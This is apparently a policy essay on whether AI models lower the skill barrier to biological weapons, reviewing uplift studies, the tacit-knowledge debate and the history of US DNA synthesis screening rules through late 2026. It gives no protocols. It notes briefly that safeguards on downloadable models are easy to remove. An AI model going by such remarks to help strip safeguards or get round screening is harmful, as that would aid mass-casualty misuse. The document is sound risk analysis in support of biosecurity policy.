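The founders of synthetic biology set out to make living things easier to engineer, and some warned that this would include dangerous organisms. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, trace the warning to leaders of the field such as Drew Endy and Rob Carlson, who expected the skills and tools to spread beyond anyone's control. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge." The idea that standard parts, kits and cheap DNA would replace training is usually called de-skilling.

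The idea reached the top of the US government. A commission set up under President George W. Bush warned that, unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought they were more likely to manage a biological attack than a nuclear one. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that someone with college-level chemistry and biology could make a crude but effective weapon. No mass biological attack followed, but this counts only mildly against the forecasters because governments had spent heavily on preventing one.

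Jefferson and colleagues, social scientists at King's College London, called de-skilling a myth. They meant that it was a misleading assumption that influenced policy, and they did not deny that a threat existed. They relied on research by Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had studied the American and Soviet weapons programs and found that much of what made such work succeed was never written down.

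Tacit knowledge comes in several kinds. Some of it scientists could write down but haven't bothered to, or don't want to. Some is physical skill, like a surgeon's, which a beginner has to practice to acquire. The rest belongs to teams whose members know different things and have learned to work together. A standard set of biological parts doesn't supply any of this. Participants at a 2014 workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that airplanes are also made of well-understood parts, yet members of the public can't build and fly one.

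Jefferson and colleagues also looked at beginners. In iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer living cells, professors give the teams a lot of help, and the trained biologists tend to do the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn that work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics. Members of an amateur group in Manchester had trouble even measuring tiny amounts of liquid, which the more experienced members said had taken weeks to learn.

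The more synthetic biologists claim to have made biology easy, the more reason there is to worry that other people could misuse it. Some of the alarm therefore came from accepting the field's promotional claims without question.

### Poliovirus and the unwritten step

Both sides cite the poliovirus that Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, built in 2002 from a published sequence and mail-order DNA. The result did not surprise specialists, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Biologists had worked out the virus's sequence in 1981 and soon afterwards shown that cells given a DNA copy of it would produce the virus. But they had made that copy from the virus itself, whereas Wimmer's team started without any virus. Wimmer said the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without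 needing the real thing." DNA companies took the warning seriously and began to develop checks on orders.

Vogel interviewed the team and concluded instead that someone with the paper and the DNA could still have failed. One of the hardest parts of the experiment depended on a craft-like technique that took local experience to get right, and the published protocols did not show how difficult it was.

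Wimmer and Vogel were both right, because they were answering different questions. The experiment showed that experts no longer needed a sample of the virus, which made guarding samples less useful, but it didn't show what untrained people could do. Still, a gap in a published protocol is a weak barrier over the long run, since somebody can fill it. The scientists could evidently explain the difficulty to Vogel, a social scientist. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, two RAND scientists demonstrated that commercial AI models could help with the trickiest stage of assembling the virus's genetic material. A beginner would still have to carry out the instructions, however good they were.

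### Aum Shinrikyo

Between 1990 and 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. It had a well-equipped laboratory and a large scientific library, but it did not make anyone ill. Jefferson and colleagues conclude that the cult had not taken even the first substantive step toward an effective biological weapon. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, so it had the will to kill and some technical ability.

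For the skeptics, this shows that money and equipment can't replace skill and good organization. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that state programs had struggled for years to turn laboratory results into weapons, even with experts on hand. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, drew a more worrying conclusion in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. If would-be attackers failed largely because they couldn't get the right expertise, giving everyone an expert adviser removes one of the obstacles.

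Both readings attribute the cult's failure to the same cause but differ on whether that cause would stop a similar group now. A single failure in the 1990s isn't enough evidence to settle that. An adviser could correct a scientific mistake more easily than a management problem, because members of a secretive group may not ask the right questions, or may not dare to give their leader the answers.

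The anthrax letters of 2001 killed people, and according to the official account the sender was a biodefense scientist with decades of experience. This fits the skeptics' view that skill matters, but it also shows that a skill barrier doesn't stop people who already have the skill. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, everyone else is protected because people with the motive rarely have the expertise as well.

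### How long it takes to learn

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists challenged the skeptics in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They object to grouping all laboratory skills together, because some take days to learn and others take years. They base their estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time needed to learn it |
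|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a method to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They point out that American colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, that about 7,500 students compete in iGEM each year, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Their argument depends on the claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. That claim is hard to debate in public without creating an information hazard.

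The iGEM figures are weaker evidence than they seem that practical know-how is becoming less of a barrier to misuse, because those students have teachers and a terrorist usually wouldn't. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, trades that people learn by watching someone else and failing under supervision. Still, the barrier is weakening as more people learn basic laboratory work every year, and a trained biologist who decides to do harm wouldn't need a teacher.

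The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself some difficult chemistry and built a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can learn practical work from written sources. It is weaker evidence about biology, because Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon but failed completely with biological ones.

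### The argument about AI

The case for worrying about language models has the same shape as the older case about synthetic biology:

1. A lack of information and expert advice has kept some people who want to cause mass harm from doing so.
2. AI models supply the information.
3. They can also coach people through practical work, by suggesting what went wrong and what to try next.
4. So more people could cause mass harm.

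In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people," and that if enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, one eventually will. His conclusion also depends on such people existing and being willing to try. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He thinks most people don't want to do it.

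AI companies' frequent reply that their models repeat public information is a weak answer to concerns about unskilled attackers. Jasper Götting of SecureBio points out that typing a question and getting a complete answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a modern restatement of the skeptics' case, argues that people overrate written knowledge and underrate the work of joining all the stages of a project and building an organization that lasts. If so, the main obstacles could remain even if a model answered every technical question correctly. By contrast, Harvard's Belfer Center sees lowered barriers as the most immediate risk from AI in biology, partly because models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

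### Written tests

The first experiments on uplift gave reassuring results. In early 2024, RAND had teams plan biological attacks on paper and found no significant difference between plans made with a language model and those made with only the internet. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 100 biologists and students, and that half gave slightly better answers, though the difference could have been due to chance. These results are now only of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's and nobody did any laboratory work. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model gave experts a measurable benefit, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025).

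SecureBio and academic partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure practical knowledge. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker must identify the likely problem. They wrote the questions so that people could not answer them with a web search. TIME reported that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

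The test's scoring and conditions are strict, so a score of 22% doesn't mean that virologists fail at most of their work. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time on the shortest lists and 0.1% on the longest. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, while in a real laboratory they would have days and many colleagues to consult. Even so, the models' lead over the experts is large and has grown.

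OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which models and 19 scientists with PhDs answered 108 open-ended questions about errors in common laboratory protocols. The median scientist scored 42%, and every model that OpenAI compared, including o3, scored lower. But all of the models beat the human average on a separate set of virology questions from SecureBio. In mid-2025, then, whether AI outperformed experts depended on the format of the questions, though those models are now more than a year old.

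A model's own score also doesn't measure how well people perform when they use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people and models together in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a joint project of Scale AI and SecureBio. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added about halfway through. Ten people without scientific training took the written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer tasks on a computer.

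The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had half an hour at most.

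The exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology exercise in which both groups received the key scientific paper and AI gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the hard part had been finding the paper. If they are right, AI's main contribution to that exercise would have been to find it.

Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices ignored good advice or failed to ask for it, a problem that is likely to shrink as people get used to AI. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, which is a poor result for the safeguards of early 2025. It is weak evidence about Anthropic's later filters, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model to have them.

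### 153 novices in a laboratory

None of these tests required laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment that did. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

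The participants came for up to 39 four-hour sessions and tried five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in using AI. The AI group had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The researchers who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

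AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

The details are less reassuring. In one task, 69% of the AI group kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

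With so few people finishing, the main comparison could have missed a real effect. Suppose three independent tasks each have a 40% chance of success. The chance of finishing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, which is about five people in a group of 77. If AI raised each chance to 45%, the combined chance would be 9.1%, or about seven people. The overall success rate would be about 40% higher, but the researchers would see only two more people finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

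So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but poor evidence against a modest one. It also gave some support to each side of the older dispute. The skeptics could cite the 94% of participants who failed, and Jia and colleagues could cite the cell-growing task. The researchers had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned it alone.

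Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. The AI users became less confident in the models over the eight weeks, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." Novices had no way to recognize these errors, which a trained biologist might have caught.

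### Bad advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reexamined the trial's records to find out why AI had helped so little. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer and then work with them by hand. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis credited 56 with the right choice. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

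The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 people who used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more who used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people therefore had any chance of success at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

The 41% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else, and 17 of the 29 still failed. But the correction matters for predicting the effect of newer models, which give better advice but don't make a novice's hands steadier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but this is still a prediction because nobody has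 published a trial of similar size with the newer models.

Such trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. One of the senior researchers wrote in a post for the evaluator METR (2026) that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The post proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quick written tests are still informative. Companies could rely on those tests only while models did worse than experts, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass them.

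### Assessments since the trial

More recent assessments agree that models contain extensive knowledge, but differ on how much that matters. According to Hindustan Times, the UK's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes an April New York Times report on specialists who test chatbots for companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a model "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it."

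Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The testers are well placed to recognize dangerous advice, so their alarm deserves weight. But they already knew the subject and had no comparison group working without AI, so their reports can't show how much a novice would gain. Experts told the Times that an attack would take a lot of expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

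Drew Endy had once predicted that nobody could control the spread of synthetic biology. But in a September 2026 New York Times analysis, summarized by the Greek news site Enikos, he judged that chatbots' net effect on biosecurity risk had so far been relatively limited. He was more concerned about biological AI models.

Beginners have found those models hard to use, but this barrier may also be falling. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks on a computer. The agents could choose biological software and begin to operate it. The study did not establish whether they could use it to design anything dangerous, and the report recommends testing that next.

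RAND also tested models that anyone can download. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that they were nearly as capable as the leading closed models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The expert adviser that worries Donoughe is therefore available in a form no company can monitor. Guerra also says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole path.

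Automated laboratories might eventually do the hands-on work for a user. In November 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) thinks such systems could reduce the practical skill that a user needs. But some of that skill has moved to other people, who built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations also involved only DNA, not living cells. An attacker would need to own such a laboratory or deceive the people who run it.

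### From a test score to an attack

A high score on a virology test shows that a model can recognize the right answer once someone has described the problem clearly. A novice in the lab first has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to report. That may be why o3 could outscore most virologists on the test and still be of little use to the people in Active Site's trial.

Completing a harmless laboratory task is closer to carrying out a real attack, but still easier. The trial provided a working laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, and participants did not have to combine them into one project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the tasks in secret, and would then face the organizational problems that defeated Aum Shinrikyo.

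In other respects it made them harder. Participants had eight weeks, worked alone and could not study at home, whereas a determined group might have years and could recruit a biologist. Many participants never learned to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The METR post acknowledges that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

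Models now have most of the written knowledge that a beginner lacks, so for someone with a good model, lack of information is a much weaker barrier than it was in 2002. Lack of practical skill still stopped most novices in the only large-scale trial, but the models caused some of those failures, and since mid-2025 models have become better at the kind of advice that failed there. No public study has tested whether AI helps with organization and management, the barriers that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasized. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or making a dangerous agent in an unsupervised laboratory.

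Novices may also be the wrong group to focus on. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from AI because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. Enikos reports that Anthropic said in September that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who might have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, and that some of the suspicious requests from abroad appeared to come from state laboratories. Such users already have the practical skill, so trials with undergraduates reveal little about how much AI helps them. The METR post calls for studies of expert teams, but these teams are harder to recruit and supervise safely, and their success at original research is harder to measure.

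Because of this uncertainty, Guerra proposes putting obstacles along the whole path instead of relying on any one of them. Even someone with expertise and good advice still needs physical materials, and a company that sells DNA can refuse their order.

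## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A digital design is harmless until someone makes the molecule, and laboratories commonly buy their DNA from companies. In synthesis screening, these companies check what customers have ordered, and who they are, before shipping anything.

A DNA order shows exactly what the customer wants, whereas a company that runs a chatbot often has to guess why someone is asking. There are also far fewer DNA suppliers than laboratories or AI users, and screening works the same way whether a design came from a textbook or an AI model. But people can get some pathogens without a DNA company, by taking them from nature or stealing them. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, also warns that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch, according to a Chinese summary of a report in *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

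### What a supplier does with an order

The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known sequences. It flags anything that looks like a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The supplier also confirms the customer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job.

A specialist then examines the flagged orders and may ask the customer for more information, such as what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory can need the same sequence as an attacker, so the specialist often has to judge the customer more than the DNA. The supplier then fills or refuses the order, and it can report a suspicious request to the FBI. It also keeps a record so that investigators can later trace who bought what.

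Most of the expense comes from false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from someone planning an attack, and its software flags 1% of all orders. Reviewers must then check 1,000 flagged orders to find the dangerous one, which won't be among them if the software missed it. A reviewer who has cleared several hundred harmless orders in a row will probably expect the next one to be harmless too.

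If each flag takes two hours, 1,000 flags take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one specialist. If that year costs the company $150,000, it adds $1.50 to the average order. That would hardly matter for a gene that sells for several hundred dollars, but it could wipe out the profit on a short piece that sells for ten. These figures are invented, but Gronvall described the same problem to KPBS (2019). The price of making genes keeps falling, while a near match still takes up a highly paid employee's time.

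A supplier can reduce the number of flags by making the software less sensitive, but the software is then more likely to miss a dangerous order. Knowing the customers helps more. If 900 of the 1,000 flags come from laboratories whose work the supplier already understands, reviewers can spend most of their time on the other 100. But giving familiar laboratories less scrutiny would also help an insider, such as the Army scientist whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters.

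### From one company to an industry code

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first. Epstein and colleagues recount that the company tested a program called Blackwatch after the anthrax letters. The program compared orders with the genomes of select agents, and the company did not have to send its customers' designs, which were often trade secrets, to an outside database.

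In 2004, two years after scientists built poliovirus from mail-order DNA, the Harvard biologist George Church circulated one of the first proposals to screen every DNA order. Church also wanted licenses for synthesis machines and the chemicals they use. Under his proposal, a national clearinghouse would investigate matches, look for related orders at other companies and contact the police if necessary. The proposal also covered how to test the system and pay for it, which governments did not seriously consider until about twenty years later.

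That December, Congress passed a law that addressed only smallpox. It made synthesizing the virus without permission a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law covered any virus that shared more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative used as the vaccine. DNA companies worried that an innocent order could make them accomplices to a serious felony.

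In June 2006 the *Guardian* published "Did anyone order smallpox?" One of its reporters had used an invented company name and the address of a house in London to order a fragment of smallpox DNA, which arrived by mail. The story showed that many companies did not check their orders, or did not always do so, and it led to calls for regulation. It did not show that anyone could get smallpox this way. The fragment was 78 units long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, and the reporter had asked scientists to help choose one that posed as little hazard as possible. Some biosecurity specialists also pointed out that buying a fragment is only the start of a long and complicated process.

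That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to make their security practices consistent. They also wanted to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened, and to avoid more laws like the one on smallpox. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A different group, founded by five German firms, spent 2008 and 2009 drafting a code of conduct under which software would find the closest known match to each order and a human expert would then look at it. In mid-2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper and faster method in which software alone would check orders against a list of worrying sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war." Critics said the automated method would catch less than the screening many firms already did, and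 the two companies had withdrawn it by September.

The German group finished its code in early November 2009. About two weeks later, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol was very similar to the German code and also required an expert to review worrying matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0 had wanted to do without human reviewers but accepted them within months, probably because the expense was easier to bear once their main competitors had promised to do the same.

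### Voluntary guidance

The US government also preferred a voluntary approach. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued for one on the grounds that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. Industry guidelines could adapt faster, with government policy encouraging companies to follow them.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) followed this advice. It covered only double-stranded DNA, and asked suppliers to check their customers and to screen sequences, mainly for matches to pathogens and toxins that the law already controlled. Some commenters on the draft had asked for a government list of approved customers. HHS refused because companies would have had to share their customer lists and someone would have had to update the government's list constantly. It also declined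 to supply a database of dangerous sequences, since nobody could yet say objectively which ones belonged in it.

Many suppliers welcomed a common standard, though some complained that it was lower than the one they already followed. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organization, found that most companies complied. It also noted that federally funded scientists bought a very large share of the DNA sold in the United States. If the government required them to use only suppliers that screened orders, almost every company would have a strong reason to screen. The NSABB had recommended such a requirement in 2006.

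HHS expanded the guidance in October 2023 but kept it voluntary. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), scientists could now convert one kind of genetic material into another, so suppliers needed to treat all kinds with equal care. Benchtop synthesis machines had also become more common. The new version covered DNA and RNA in every form, and it also applied to the makers of the machines, resellers and the scientists who use the material.

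By then the weaknesses of a voluntary system were clear. A survey of 18 suppliers published in 2024 found that their screening differed in sensitivity and in how they checked that it worked. In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders connected with the 1918 flu virus that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. The IGSC, to which twelve of the companies belonged, called the study misleading and said its members had screened correctly because they knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but it confirms how much suppliers rely on an institution's reputation.

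Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* why such a company would ask for regulation. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. As the price of DNA falls, the competitor's advantage grows. A rule that applies to everyone removes that advantage, so careful companies have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to want one. They would also suffer if someone did harm with DNA from a careless rival, because customers and governments would probably blame the whole industry.

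### How AI changed the politics

Screening was a specialist subject until politicians began to worry about AI. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. AI does not account for the whole increase, because COVID-19 had also made biosecurity more prominent, but the decisive step came in a federal order on AI.

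In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the White House science office to write a screening framework and told agencies to make following it a condition of research funding. The office published the framework in April 2024 and revised it in September. Federally funded scientists would have to buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier qualified by declaring that it complied. Biden also told two federal agencies to develop ways of testing such claims, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

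The funding requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which targeted gain-of-function research and also called for a replacement framework within about three months. ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said that agencies would "revise or replace" the framework, while Epstein and colleagues describe it as rescinded. They also heard from researchers who could not tell whether even the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied.

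The confusion lasted about a year and a half. At the start of October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still warned companies that a stricter standard under the 2024 framework would begin on October 13, and that the government had not issued the guidance they needed to apply it. A supplier that prepared for that date would have seen new rules replace the standard about three weeks later.

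Outside government, support for a legal requirement had become unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), as the main organizers of a letter published on June 3, 2026, that asked legislators to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Executives of several DNA companies also signed, as did Drew Endy and Sayash Kapoor, who have both questioned some of the alarm about AI.

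The letter could attract skeptics because it did not require them to agree about AI. It called the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening would be worthwhile anyway, since scientists had recognized the need for decades. It also argued for keeping records, so that if a dangerous order got through, investigators could trace it to the buyer. Knowing this may make people less willing to try.

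AI companies give up little by supporting screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers and hardly slows AI development. The AI chief executives who signed were asking Congress to regulate another industry. That doesn't make them wrong, and leaders of that industry signed too, but we can't infer much from the AI executives' signatures about which limits on AI models they would accept.

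### The national policy of November 2026

The White House issued its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. Officials call the policy NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that has long promoted screening, describes the policy's rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

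Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen its orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested and approved. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. It will also test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past their checks.

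This is the main improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers' own assurances. Reporting is also stricter. Verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't stay silent about a suspicious order.

Benchtop machines are harder to supervise because the owner makes the DNA without placing an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, while NSTM-6 also controls their use. A new machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, and it may work offline only in limited ways that NIST has checked. Gronvall points out that the rule does nothing about the many machines already in laboratories. According to 王, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require it.

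The penalties include liability under the False Claims Act and loss of federal funding for up to five years, similar to those in the July 2026 research policy. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last starting in October 2027.

Whether this works depends largely on NIST. It has to write the standards, build the list and test the screeners in less than a year, and the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding." Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would come. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the researchers who placed the test orders in 2024, also supported the policy, but he found some of its key wording vague and expected a lot of extra work for university biosafety officers. If NIST is late, scientists in October 2027 could have few certified suppliers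 to choose from, despite being required to use them.

### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

NSTM-6 does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. Under the policy, officials should carry it out in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in it to make this happen.

The gap is serious because the buyers who worry people most, such as a terrorist group or a lone extremist, are unlikely to hold a federal research grant. The policy can stop them only indirectly, if suppliers that want federally funded customers decide to screen everyone. Many probably will, since running two systems is a nuisance and most large suppliers already screen. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it may attract buyers who want to avoid questions.

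The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would close most of the gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. It would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including foreign companies. The Commerce Department would have to write the rules within a year and review them at least every two years. Inspectors would audit suppliers and test them at random, and a court could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on a company. The bill would also set up a confidential way to spot related orders at different suppliers, much as Church had suggested.

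The Office of Senator Cotton lists the suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's endorsers. Several provisions would suit suppliers. They could offer faster review to universities with a good record, would not have to check customers who order clearly harmless sequences, and would get a grace period to fix the problem if they failed a test.

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on August 31, 2026, and sent to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). S. 3741 went to the Senate's commerce and science committee. In mid-November neither had become law, and NTI was asking their sponsors to combine them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Both bills expire if they have not passed by then, and supporters would have to reintroduce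 them. The open letter had asked for action in the current session.

A more modest bill, H.R. 3029, has gone further. It would have NIST develop screening standards without requiring anyone to use them. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) shows that the bill moved from the House to the Senate in July 2026. It could still be useful, because NSTM-6 gives NIST similar work but the funding for that work is uncertain.

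Some states have also tried to promote screening. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to adopt guidance on buying only from suppliers with safeguards, and legislators in California and New York have proposed wider requirements. In Maryland, a bill to certify suppliers failed in 2021 after a trade association objected to a patchwork of state rules. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks buyers could easily get around a state requirement by ordering from elsewhere. A national requirement is open to the same objection, because buyers could order from other countries.

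### From known sequences to dangerous functions

Most screening software checks whether an order resembles a sequence already in a database. This made sense when anyone who wanted a dangerous protein had to copy one from nature. The 2025 Microsoft study showed that AI had made such copying less necessary. The software makers fixed most of the problem, but design tools keep improving, so suppliers can't expect one update to last. Screening orders by what the sequence does would be more durable.

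Before that study, governments had already begun to judge sequences by what they did rather than what they resembled, partly to reduce false alarms. Every microbe has genes for routine tasks, and these may be no more harmful in a dangerous species than in any other. The 2010 guidance covered any sequence unique to a controlled agent, even a harmless one. The final version of the 2024 framework covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or poisoning. From October 2026, it would also have covered such sequences in organisms that are on no list.

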